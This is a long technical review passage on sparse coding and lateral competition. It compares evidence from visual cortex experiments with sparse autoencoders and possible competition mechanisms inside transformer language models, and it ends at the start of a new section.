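The time constant τ sets how fast the network settles. If each element has length 1, the settled network minimises Olshausen and Field's objective, with half the squared error as the error term, |a| as the penalty and no negative coefficients. Each active unit stops where a further small increase would add as much to the penalty as it removed from the error, and a silent unit stays silent because any activity would add more than it removed.

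In a two-unit example of this effect, the elements are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which overlap by 0.8. The input is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.1.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary element | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Drive | 1 | 0.8 |
| Output from thresholding the drive | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Output after competition | 0.9 | 0 |

At an output of 0.9, unit 1 subtracts 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from unit 2's drive of 0.8. The remaining 0.08 is below the threshold, so unit 2 is silent and sends no inhibition back. *Sparse coding via thresholding and local competition in neural circuits* describes the competition as usually one-way. Competition also makes the reconstruction more accurate. Thresholding alone reconstructs the input as (1.46, 0.42), because both units represent the same pattern, whereas competition gives (0.9, 0).

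This effect, called explaining away, takes time to develop. If both units start from zero, unit 2 also becomes active at first. Its activity peaks at about 0.28 after 1.4 time constants, and it takes about 11 time constants to fall silent.

### Predictions for cortex

If V1 works like the LCA, suppression should be strongest between cells with similar receptive fields. In the LCA, raising unit 1's output by 0.1 lowers unit 2's input by 0.08 when their patterns overlap by 0.8, but by only 0.02 when the overlap is 0.2. If two units have opposite patterns, their overlap is negative and they excite each other.

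A stimulus should also be able to suppress a cell without changing what is in the cell's receptive field. Suppose the input in the example changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.75). Unit 1's drive is still 1, because it doesn't depend on the second number. But the new input points exactly along unit 2's element, so unit 2 settles at 1.15 and unit 1 settles at 0. If unit 1 only filtered its input and applied a threshold, it would respond at 0.9 to both inputs. Sparse coding therefore predicts that stimuli outside a V1 cell's receptive field will often suppress its response.

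Finally, responses should sharpen over time, as some of the units that initially respond fall silent. The cells Vinje and Gallant recorded often fired briefly at the start of a fixation and then quietened. But a cell can also quieten without competition, for example because its input connections temporarily weaken, so this pattern alone is weak evidence.

### Simulating effects from outside the receptive field

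Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, tested the prediction about surrounding stimuli by simulating published animal experiments with the LCA. They used natural images to train a dictionary with four times as many elements as pixels, and treated 72 of its units as recorded cells. They used the same parameters for all the main results.

The clearest case is end-stopping, in which a cell responds less to a bar once the bar extends beyond the cell's receptive field. Some model units also responded less, because their drive levelled off when the bar extended past the field but the inhibition they received kept growing. Most of that inhibition came from units with overlapping fields along the same line, which represented the longer bar better.

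The model also reproduced several effects of gratings. Enlarging a patch of grating suppressed some units, and a surround at a unit's preferred orientation suppressed the unit more than a perpendicular surround did. As in cats, large patches caused little suppression in most units, and the amount of suppression varied widely among the rest. The table compares the size of other effects with recordings from cats and monkeys.

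| Measurement | Recordings | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred patch size at low contrast, relative to high contrast | 2.3 in one study | 1.16 |
| Largest response with a surround, relative to none: high contrast | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| Largest response with a surround, relative to none: low contrast | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| Response with a perpendicular grating on top, relative to none: low contrast | 0.11 | 0.59 |
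| Response with a perpendicular grating on top, relative to none: high contrast | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The model reproduced the direction of every effect, but each was weaker than in real cells. At low contrast, adding a perpendicular grating removed 89 percent of the response in cats and only 41 percent in the model. Zhu and Rozell suggested that part of the difference arises because responses level off at high contrast in real cells but not in the model.

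The match also depended on stopping the competition early. For moving gratings, the network had only about a thirtieth of a second per image. When Zhu and Rozell let it settle fully, far too many units fell silent. They concluded that the sparse coding objective is enough to produce the effects, but that matching the variety among real cells also requires realistic time constants. With other settings, the model reproduced experiments whose results conflicted with those in the main comparison. They speculated that these settings might correspond to different species or levels of anaesthesia. If so, researchers would have to fix the settings by an independent measurement before the model could firmly predict the result of any one experiment.

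### More inhibition or less excitation

A simulation can't show that the same mechanism operates in V1. Sachdev, Krause and Mazer (2012), in *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices*, distinguish suppression, a fall in firing, from inhibition, one possible cause. A cell may also fire less because it receives less excitation. A wide stimulus could weaken the signals that reach V1 from the thalamus, the relay between the eyes and the cortex. V1 cells would then fire less without inhibiting one another.

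Sachdev and colleagues list four predictions of the view that inhibition within V1 causes the suppression. Wide stimuli should:

- increase the inhibitory signals that suppressed cells receive
- make inhibitory cells fire more
- reveal larger receptive fields in inhibitory cells than in the cells they inhibit
- raise the firing of excitatory cells whose fields lie near the edge of the stimulus.

Haider and colleagues tested the first prediction in 2010 by recording from inside V1 cells in anaesthetised cats. They showed natural films either only within the receptive field or across a wider area, as Vinje and Gallant had done when they found sparser responses. In excitatory cells, the wider films made inhibitory potentials about 40 percent larger. The increase occurred during particular parts of the films, as expected if it depended on what the surround contained.

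Ozeki and colleagues had found something different in 2009. When they used gratings instead of films, larger stimuli reduced both the excitation and the inhibition that cells received. This looks like a withdrawal of input from outside V1, but inhibition within V1 could also have caused it. Excitatory cells in V1 drive inhibitory cells as well as one another, so a push to the inhibitory cells can leave both groups less active. A simple network shows how. Let the activity of the excitatory cells, E, and of the inhibitory cells, I, settle where

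E = 1.5E − I + 10

I = E + s

where s is extra drive from the surround. Without a surround, E and I are both 20. If s is 2, E falls to 16 and I falls to 18. The inhibitory cells end up less active even though they received extra drive, because they lost more input from the excitatory cells than they gained. A fall in both excitation and inhibition therefore can't show where the suppression began.

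Other evidence suggests that different effects arise in different places. Sachdev and colleagues note that many surround effects depend strongly on orientation, which fits a cortical origin. But several studies suggest that when adding a perpendicular grating suppresses a cell's response, the suppression begins before the cortex. In 2006, for example, Priebe and Ferster recorded from inside cells and found that the added grating reduced both excitation and inhibition, consistent with weaker input from the thalamus. Zhu and Rozell's network reproduced this effect through competition between cortical units, so a model can match the direction of an effect and still have the wrong mechanism.

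The connections from the thalamus might also make responses sparser without competition between V1 cells. *Push-Pull Receptive Field Organization and Synaptic Depression* (Kremkow, Perrinet and colleagues, 2016) models two features of these connections. In a push-pull arrangement, light at one position excites a cell and darkness at the same position inhibits it. In synaptic depression, a connection weakens briefly after use. Both could help produce the sparse, precisely timed responses that natural scenes evoke.

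### Stimulating one cell at a time

Stimulating a V1 cell directly avoids much of this ambiguity, because the image and the signals it sends to V1 stay the same. Chettih and Harvey did this in awake mice in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1* (2019). They gave a few excitatory cells a light-sensitive protein. While the mouse viewed a faint grating, they used a laser to add about six spikes to one cell at a time and imaged the responses of nearby cells. On control trials, they aimed the laser at places without a light-sensitive cell.

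The experiment covered 518 stimulated cells and 153,689 pairs of cells. On average, stimulating one excitatory cell suppressed the others, so the effect must have passed through inhibitory cells. The effect depended on distance. Cells less than 70 micrometres away tended to become more active, suppression was strongest at about 110 micrometres, and the effects roughly cancelled out beyond 300 micrometres.

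After allowing for distance, Chettih and Harvey found more suppression between cells with similar tuning than between cells with different tuning, as the LCA predicts. When the grating matched the stimulated cell's preferred orientation, the other cells' combined response to that orientation fell by about 2 percent, and a decoder became about 2 percent less accurate at identifying the orientation from their activity.

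These are large effects for six spikes, but too small to measure in a single pair of cells. The researchers repeated each stimulation 150 to 200 times and estimated that they would need about 2,500 repeats for the signal from one pair to equal the noise. They could therefore detect a trend across thousands of pairs, but not check whether the inhibition in each pair was proportional to the overlap between receptive fields.

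Some results don't fit the LCA. Similarity in orientation and temporal frequency (how fast the grating flickers or moves) predicted suppression, but similarity in spatial frequency did not, although the cells were clearly tuned to it. In the LCA, units that prefer very different spatial frequencies overlap little, so they should barely inhibit each other.

Chettih and Harvey also measured how closely two cells' activity rose and fell together over a whole session. In the most strongly correlated pairs, stimulating one cell excited the other. Suppression was strongest between cells with strongly opposed activity. If correlated activity reflects overlapping receptive fields, both effects have the opposite sign from those in the LCA. These pairs came from the top and bottom 2.5 percent, so they are exceptions to the general trend, but they show that cells in V1 do not simply inhibit each other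 in proportion to their similarity.

### Separating mixtures

Chettih and Harvey used a simple network model to show the effects of tuned suppression. They gave the network two superimposed gratings, at 60 and 120 degrees. This input also drove units that prefer 90 degrees, because they partly match both gratings. When all units inhibited each other equally, the network returned a thresholded copy of its input. When similar units inhibited each other more, the units for 60 and 120 degrees suppressed those for 90, and the network's response was close to the sum of its responses to each grating alone.

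In this model, explaining away recovers the causes of an ambiguous input. With excitation added between the most similar units, as in the recordings, the network still separated mixtures and responded more consistently to noisy input.

The experiment showed that suppression depends on tuning, but because the mice saw only single gratings, it did not show that V1 uses this suppression to separate mixtures. Testing that would require presenting mixtures of two gratings and checking whether cells tuned to an angle between those of the two gratings fall silent when the cells tuned to the gratings themselves are active.

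### Excitation between similar cells

The exceptions in the recordings agree with the anatomical finding that excitatory V1 cells with similar tuning connect to one another more often and more strongly than other pairs. These direct connections should amplify similar responses, whereas the LCA requires similar units to suppress one another.

Both can happen if similar excitatory cells also share inhibitory cells. *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks* describes a simulation of this arrangement, in which inhibitory cells learned connections to and from excitatory cells with the same tuning. When the researchers repeated Chettih and Harvey's experiment on the model, stimulating one excitatory cell suppressed others with similar tuning. *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks* (Sadeh and Clopath, 2020) also uses models to show how one cell's influence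 depends on the network's connections, and to interpret experiments with apparently contradictory results.

The number of stimulated cells also matters. *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* (2024) reports experiments on groups of cells in mouse V1. As in the single-cell experiment, stimulation mostly suppressed the network and activated some nearby cells, but suppression between similar cells was much weaker. The study suggests several reasons for the difference. Most connections in cortex are weak, so extra spikes in ten cells may have a different effect from spikes in one. The effect also depended on how compact the group was, which doesn't apply to a single cell. In the single-cell experiment, Chettih and Harvey also excluded more of the closest pairs and always showed a visual stimulus.

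In *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of group size. They stimulated more than 1,000 groups of 1 to 100 excitatory cells while mice looked at a grey screen. The cells in each group shared a preferred orientation. They then decoded orientation from the activity of cells outside the stimulated area, using a decoder trained on responses to real gratings. Stimulating one or two cells made the decoder less likely to output their preferred orientation, while stimulating 10 to 100 made it more likely.

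This is a problem for the basic LCA, in which inhibition from similar units adds up, so stimulating more of them should increase the suppression of other similar units, not reverse it. In V1, stimulating large groups did suppress other excitatory cells on average, but it suppressed those with perpendicular tuning most. The comparison is limited, though, because without visual input the cells had no image to compete to represent. Stimulating groups of different sizes while the animal views natural images would show which effect dominates in ordinary vision.

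### The inhibitory cells responsible

Ogando and colleagues also identified a likely pathway for the competition. V1 has several types of inhibitory cell, including somatostatin cells and parvalbumin cells, named for proteins they contain. Stimulating excitatory cells activated somatostatin cells, especially those with the same preferred orientation, but made parvalbumin cells less active. The researchers then stimulated groups of about 11 similarly tuned somatostatin cells, which most strongly suppressed excitatory cells with the same tuning.

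Excitatory cells can therefore suppress similar cells by activating somatostatin cells with the same tuning. The 2025 experiment supports the general arrangement in *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks*, but not the model's use of parvalbumin cells.

In a further experiment, Ogando and colleagues stimulated somatostatin cells while the mice viewed gratings. The decoder's errors fell by 27 percent when the cells' preferred orientation was close to that of the grating, but did not fall significantly otherwise. The extra inhibition reduced the evidence for orientations 45 degrees away from the grating and preserved the evidence for the correct one.

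Ogando and colleagues interpret this result as explaining away. It is good causal evidence that tuned inhibition helps V1 distinguish similar orientations. But each image contained only one orientation, so the inhibition might have helped simply by narrowing the cells' tuning. Images with mixed orientations would again be a stricter test of explaining away.

Cells in cortex don't always compete most with cells that have similar preferences. *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition* describes experiments on touch in which cells that preferred one side of the body competed strongly with cells that preferred the other. Deflecting a whisker also greatly reduced the response to artificial stimulation. The study concludes that inhibition enforces sparse activity in the upper layers of the cortex, but competition between cells with different preferences doesn't remove duplicate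 descriptions.

### Connections that the basic model lacks or cannot have

The LCA also differs from V1 in its wiring. Its units interact directly only if their dictionary elements overlap, whereas stimuli up to 12 degrees of visual angle away can change a V1 cell's response. In *Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects*, Capparelli, Pawelzik and Ernst (2019) argued that Zhu and Rozell's explanation can therefore apply to only a small part of the effects found in experiments. Zhu and Rozell had acknowledged this limit and suggested that influence might spread indirectly, through chains of overlapping units.

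Capparelli and colleagues instead added long-range connections. In natural scenes, an edge in one place often continues in the next, so their model learns which elements tend to occur together in neighbouring patches. It then describes each patch by a combined activity

r = a + Ca′

where a is the activity of the patch's own units, a′ is the activity of the units in the neighbouring patch, and C contains the learned relationships. The own units respond only to what the neighbour has not already accounted for.

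In a version with one element per patch, suppose that the element is present at strength 1, the threshold is 0.1 and C is 0.3. If the neighbouring patch is blank, both a and r settle at 0.9. If the neighbour contains the same element, a falls to 0.69 but r stays at 0.9. Excitatory long-range connections thus suppress one population without changing the other.

When Capparelli and colleagues trained the full model on natural images, most long-range connections joined units with similar preferred orientations, as in V1. The model reproduced several well-known surround effects. It also predicted that these effects would differ between the two populations, which might occupy different layers of the cortex. Recordings from both layers could test this prediction.

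Even with long-range connections, a single unit in the LCA can excite some units and inhibit others, whereas cortical cells are generally either excitatory or inhibitory. SAILnet, the spiking network of Zylberberg and colleagues, also let its output units inhibit one another directly. Zhu and Rozell pointed out that separate inhibitory cells could deliver the inhibition, and that several different circuits could perform the same calculation.

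In *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, Ruslim, Spencer and colleagues (2025) built a network of 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory spiking cells. The model includes excitatory connections between excitatory cells and direct thalamic input to inhibitory cells. Both exist in V1, but an earlier model with separate inhibitory cells had left them out. Connections change according to the timing of spikes at each end, and the learning rules do not explicitly minimise the sparse coding objective.

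After training on natural images, the network had Gabor-like receptive fields, sparse responses and little correlation between cells. Inhibition rose and fell with excitation. These results answer the objection that realistic cell types and local learning rules would prevent a sparse code from forming. The model explains less convincingly why V1 activity is low, because one of its rules adjusts each cell's threshold to keep its average firing rate at a preset target. The model also covers only one small image patch and connects every cortical cell to every other, so it doesn't address the objection about distance.

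### Divisive normalisation and predictive coding

Most of these results also fit other theories of V1. In divisive normalisation, each unit divides its drive by the activity of a larger group:

Rₖ = bₖ / (σ + Σⱼ bⱼ)

With σ = 1, division reduces the drives of 1 and 0.8 from the example to responses of 0.36 and 0.29. The ratio between them stays the same, whereas the LCA silences unit 2. Paiton and colleagues show that competition in the LCA makes a unit respond less when a stimulus moves away from the unit's preferred pattern, even if the unit's own drive stays the same. A filter followed by a threshold can't do this. But normalisation can also make a unit's response depend on the rest of the population, so such an effect is not specific to sparse coding.

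Chettih and Harvey's results count against normalisation by a uniform group, because that would not produce more suppression between similar cells. Normalisation that gives similar cells more weight could produce this pattern. Zhu and Rozell add that competition itself might work by division instead of subtraction.

Predictive coding is even harder to separate from sparse coding. In this theory, some cells signal the difference between the input and the brain's prediction of it. Zhu and Rozell note that a model combining predictive coding with competition reproduces most of the same surround effects and also has sparse activity. They argue that their own model is better supported because it matches the variety among cells, but the other model had not yet been tested on this. According to Paiton, a small change makes the LCA equivalent to a single layer of the standard predictive coding model.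 Ruslim and colleagues describe their network as performing a single-layer form of predictive coding.

None of the stimulation experiments described here distinguishes sparse coding from predictive coding. Finding cells that signal errors would help to do so. In the two-unit example, the error starts at (1, 0) and shrinks to (0.1, 0) as the network settles. A cell that signalled this error would respond strongly at first and then weaken, even while its preferred stimulus was present, whereas unit 1's activity rises to 0.9 and stays there.

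### Finding the competition and changing it

A claim that a system computes a sparse code needs direct evidence of competition. Researchers should identify which units suppress which others and show that the suppression depends on how far their dictionary elements overlap. They should then change one unit's activity while keeping the input fixed, and check whether the competing units change their activity as the sparse coding objective predicts. The experiments in mouse V1 meet part of this standard. They show that adding spikes to one cell suppresses similar cells on average, and they identify inhibitory cells that could be responsible.

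Silencing an active unit would also test the claim. In the two-unit example, silencing unit 1 should raise unit 2 from 0 to 0.7, because no other unit then accounts for the input driving it. If the units only apply thresholds, unit 2 is already at 0.7 and silencing unit 1 has no effect.

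## Is there competition or iteration in language models and their sparse autoencoders?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the language model it describes are separate systems, so competition in one would not be evidence of competition in the other. A standard SAE computes all its latents in one step, without comparing alternative descriptions of the input. A language model has more room for such a comparison because it has many layers, but the neurons within an MLP layer have no connections to one another.

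### The limit of a one-step encoder

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-step encoder can't recover every sparse description, even when a better method could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. In a simple case, three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. The encoder computes the input's component along each direction and sets negative values to zero.

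| Active features | Readings | Latents | Correct latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The encoder is right about each feature alone but halves the strengths of a pair. Other weights could correct the pair, but only by spoiling another case. The proof takes N features stored in M dimensions, with M smaller than N, and lists the encoder's readings for each feature alone as one row of a table:

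1. Row i must contain feature i's true strength in column i and no positive number elsewhere, so that only the correct latent is active.
2. When features i and j are active together, their rows add up. Latent i must still equal feature i's strength, so row j must have exactly zero in column i.
3. The same holds for every pair, so every entry off the diagonal is zero and the table has N independent rows.
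4. But the readings all come from M dimensions, which allow at most M independent rows. This contradicts step 3.

The theorem is about recovering every allowed combination exactly. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it doesn't conflict with earlier proofs that a one-step encoder can recover most combinations drawn at random, if its weights start close enough to the true dictionary. We therefore need experiments to find out how large the gap is on real activations.

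Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, proved a related limit for features that are either present or absent in noisy data. If a feature's direction partly overlaps with another's, no function of a single weighted sum can give the exact probability that the feature is present. Their example is a lawn that could be wet from rain or a sprinkler. Suppose the sprinkler adds 3 to a reading of the lawn's wetness, while rain adds 3 to the readings of both the lawn and the roof. Each cause has probability one half, and each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 1.

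When the roof reads 0, the sprinkler is more likely on than off if the lawn reads above about 1.5. When the roof reads 3, rain accounts for much of the water, so the lawn has to read above about 4.5. When the roof reads 6, the threshold stays at about 4.5, because rain was already almost certain at 3. A single weighted sum can't reproduce this pattern, because it would move the threshold by the same amount for each 3-point rise in the roof reading.

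This limit covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK SAEs once they use a fixed threshold. It affects what researchers can guarantee about an SAE. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the practical theory of when a sparse description is unique applies to the usual solutions of the sparse coding problem, and that near-linear encoders are not expressive enough to learn those solutions.

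### How much stronger encoders help

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true features and their matched latents. When they supplied the true codes for training, an encoder with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than a one-step encoder. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding with a separate search for each input beat the others by more than 10 percent on the codes. The advantage of hidden layers was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

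They then trained three encoders on activations from GPT-2, using 406 million tokens and 16,896 latents. One was the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), the model of competition in V1. They used detection to score automated descriptions of 500 latents from each encoder. They reported the scores as F1, which combines the share of active passages that were identified with the share of identified passages that were active.

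| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active latents per token | Median description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| LCA, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer had the lowest error and the most readable latents, although it also works in a single pass. The LCA used about half as many latents as the one-step encoder, ignoring values below 0.00001, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. O'Neill and colleagues had not optimised their LCA for data on this scale, so the comparison is a poor guide to what iteration can achieve. The results are still evidence against the worry that more powerful encoders produce unreadable latents.

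### What TopK and matching pursuit add

The limit that Vafaii and colleagues proved does not apply to a TopK SAE, because its latents compete for a fixed number of places. But the SAE computes their scores only once, before any latent has accounted for part of the input. Two latents with overlapping directions can therefore both be selected because of the same part of the input.

Matching pursuit, an older sparse coding algorithm, avoids this by working in steps. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built it into an SAE called MP-SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. At each step, the encoder finds the dictionary element that best matches what remains of the input and subtracts that element's contribution. In the next example, the input is (1, 0.3) and the encoder may use two elements.

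| Dictionary element | Match with the input | Match after subtracting (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If a TopK encoder used these matches as its scores, it would choose the first two elements. Matching pursuit chooses (1, 0) and then (0, 1), which describe the input exactly. The subtraction acts as lateral inhibition, but only in one direction, because an early choice suppresses its rivals and matching pursuit doesn't undo that choice if it looks poor after later steps. In the LCA, a unit that is active at first can still become inactive.

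Costa and colleagues designed MP-SAE for hierarchies in which a broad concept and its subtypes have directions at right angles, but the subtypes may overlap. On artificial hierarchies, it was the only SAE tested that preserved the structure both within and between levels. Their results on real activations come from models that process images, some of which also process text. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports that the method works in small, controlled settings where features are highly correlated. Vafaii and colleagues report that iterative encoders had produced mixed results on language models before late 2026.

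### Poor search or a poor dictionary

A better search can only choose among the elements that the dictionary contains. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs but replaced the encoder with a separate search for each input. This did not meaningfully improve recovery of the known features, because too many dictionary elements pointed in the wrong directions. Classical dictionary learning did not solve this problem either. With 5,000 features, the elements it learned had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

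*Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a more favourable result for search. Searching again for the coefficients improved both the codes and the reconstruction when the SAE had learned a good dictionary, but helped little when the dictionary was poor. A method that searched for each input during training recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. In both studies, replacing the encoder after training came too late to repair a bad dictionary.

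Vafaii and colleagues, who include Bruno Olshausen, changed both parts. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. The probability that a latent is active rises with its match to the input and falls when other active latents with overlapping directions account for the same evidence. The method runs ten rounds of updates instead of the single step.

BeFOND's learning rule is also designed to learn rare features as quickly as common ones. Under ordinary gradient descent, a feature active on one token in 10,000 is learned about 100 times more slowly than one active on one token in 100, because only the tokens where a feature is active update its direction.

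The table compares BeFOND with two alternatives on activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 524,000 latents. The probing test again checks whether a single latent can identify a concept, and the editing test checks whether changing latents alters one fact without changing the others. Like BeFOND, the mean-field method searches separately for each input, but it learns its dictionary with a standard optimiser.

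| Method | Training tokens | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| One-step JumpReLU SAE | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Mean-field, iterative | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

BeFOND has a large advantage in editing, but its advantage in probing is 1.5 percentage points and shrinks when the probe may use five latents. The mean-field method also iterates, yet it did worse than the one-step SAE, so iteration is evidently not enough by itself. Vafaii and colleagues isolated the effect of competition on artificial data by removing the interactions between latents. This hurt recovery more when the features overlapped more, and restoring only the suppressive interactions reversed much of the loss. They didn't run this test on Gemma, so it's unclear how much of the improvement there comes from competition and how much from the learning rule.

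### A better search is not evidence about the model

The competition in BeFOND or MP-SAE happens in the tool used to study the language model, not in the model itself. Better scores on artificial data don't remove Bricken and colleagues' worry that a strong encoder might recover features the language model can't access. O'Neill and colleagues reply that a single linear step is too strict a limit, since the activations come from many rounds of attention and MLP layers. That is a fair point about what the model might be able to access, but finding out whether it uses a given feature still requires a test in the model.

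Even a perfect search adds its own structure. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) set aside the encoder and derived conditions that every optimal dictionary must satisfy. One is that no latent is active only when a particular other latent is also active. Suppose a model represents "dog" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the dog is a poodle. On text about poodles, a single latent along the diagonal has a smaller sparsity penalty than one latent for each direction. The best dictionary therefore has one latent for poodles and another for all other dogs.

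An SAE's sparsity penalty alone can turn off the "dog" latent whenever the "poodle" latent is active, even though the model still represents "dog". This looks like suppression between overlapping features, so a negative relationship between two latents is weak evidence of competition in the model. It is even weaker evidence if the SAE selects latents by TopK or matching pursuit.

### Where competition could occur in a language model

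Each neuron in an MLP layer computes its activation from the layer's input alone. If a researcher silences one neuron, the others in that layer keep exactly the same activations for that token. The experiment that would be so informative in V1 has a known answer here, so competition would have to take another route:

- **Normalisation:** before each layer, the model rescales the residual stream by a measure of its length. If features at right angles have strengths of 3 and 4, the length is 5 and the first feature's rescaled strength is 0.6. Without the other feature, it would be 1. This suppresses everything equally, however much the features overlap, so it can't pick the better of two descriptions.
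- **Gating:** in many recent models, each neuron multiplies two readings of the same input. One feature can therefore switch off a neuron that responds to another, but the neuron still receives no signal from its neighbours.
- **Expert selection:** in mixture-of-experts models, the experts compete for selection by the router, but as whole groups of neurons.
- **Attention:** the weights that a token gives to earlier tokens sum to 1, so more weight on one means less on the rest. The competition is between positions in the text.
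- **Later layers:** a neuron can write a vector that cancels part of what an earlier layer wrote. Because no layer can affect an earlier one while the model processes a token, this suppression runs in one direction.

Later layers are the most promising route, because they could in principle carry out the successive steps of a search. Yu and colleagues designed a network on this principle in 2023, called CRATE. Each of its layers has an attention step that compresses the tokens towards a few simple subspaces, followed by one step of a standard sparse coding algorithm in place of the MLP:

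z′ = ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(z − Dz) − ηλ)

Here z is the token's vector, D is a learned dictionary, η is the step size and λ is the sparsity penalty. The term −DᵀDz reduces each unit's activity in proportion to the activity of units whose dictionary elements overlap with its own, as lateral inhibition does in the LCA. But each layer has its own dictionary, so the network takes one step on a different problem at each layer and doesn't converge on a solution to any of them.

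CRATE shows that a network of stacked layers can include competition and still learn useful tasks. It isn't evidence that ordinary language models work this way, because its designers built the competition in. An ordinary MLP layer has separate input and output weights, and nothing in its design makes it subtract the overlap between features. Bai and Ma later trained CRATE language models and reported that the neurons in these models were easier to interpret than those in ordinary transformers. If anything, this suggests that ordinary training doesn't arrive at the same arrangement by itself.

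### Linsefors's argument from interference

Competition is useful only if features overlap, and they may not overlap everywhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained model working near its full capacity compresses features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons. The post gives four reasons:

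- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
- Correcting the resulting errors is probably not worth the cost.
- VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into components, found fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons.

A rough calculation shows why interference could be decisive. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so if K features are active at strength 1, the reading for an absent feature varies with a standard deviation of about √(K/d). With 50 active features and 2,304 dimensions, this is 0.15, and a threshold of 0.5 would produce about 6 false readings from 16,000 absent features. If overlapping features in the MLP neurons doubled the variance, there would be about 130. These numbers assume random directions, but training could make features that often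 occur together overlap less.

The argument about error correction bears most directly on competition, since explaining away is a form of error correction. A model would have to use neurons for it that could otherwise do something else. Linsefors's view that this would take too many neurons is plausible, but as stated it is only a judgement. The evidence from VPD is more concrete, although it depends on the method finding all the components that matter.

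Other work gives the view some support. One toy model appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, which would have been a clear example of computing in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this result to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training task. The result disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

Language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons, but they could store those facts without each neuron taking part in unrelated features. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A model could then store facts in combinations of neurons, which far outnumber the neurons themselves. For example, 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs.

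Some Anthropic researchers still hold the older view that neurons contribute to several features at once. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from that premise, but much of the paper concerns the residual stream, where Linsefors also expects superposition. If Linsefors is right, MLP neurons could be sparsely active without any mechanism for choosing among overlapping descriptions, and competition would matter mainly when a layer reads from the residual stream.

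### Testing for suppression between features

We can't identify such competition from the weights alone. Turner and colleagues study what they call virtual weights, the direct effects of one feature on another through the residual stream. Because many features share a limited number of dimensions, some virtual weights are interference. These weights connect features without helping the model, and some connect features that never occur together. A negative weight between two features might therefore be either suppression that the model learned or interference.

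Experiments that add directions to the residual stream come closer. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained vectors that steer a language model towards a task when added to its activations. In some pairs, each vector steered the model well towards its own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. A sparse coder can also behave this way, as when features 1 and 3 on the circle of five directions together look like feature 2. But so can many other nonlinear systems, and because Hewitt trained the vectors to have this effect, they may be unlike the directions the model normally uses.

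A direct test would raise one feature while keeping the text the same, and follow an overlapping feature through the later layers. If their directions overlap by 0.3, adding the first at strength 2 immediately raises the reading for the second by 0.6. If later layers explain away the overlap, the second feature's effect on the model's output should then shrink back towards its original level. Researchers would need to compare this with what happens to an arbitrary direction that has the same overlap, and to a feature at right angles to the first, which would measure the effect of normalisation. They should also measure the second feature with a fixed linear reading or by its effect on the output, because a TopK SAE could produce the suppression itself.

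The converse test is to remove the first feature from a text that gives some support to both. A sparse coder should then rely more on the second feature, even though the removal lowers that feature's linear reading. None of the studies described here ran either test on a language model.

These tests apply only part of the standard used for cortex. They require that support for one description reduce the use of another when both account for the same part of the input. Lateral inhibition and settling over time aren't required, because they are predictions about how V1 would carry out the search, and a language model could spread an equivalent calculation over its layers without either.

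A model could also fail the tests and still have sparse activity. If overlapping features seldom occur together in ordinary text, fixed thresholds will usually give the right answer, and comparing the features would do little to lower the training loss. The sparsity that Tigges and colleagues found could come from such thresholds, so it doesn't show whether the model ever selects among competing descriptions.

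## Does sparseness change when the theory says it should?

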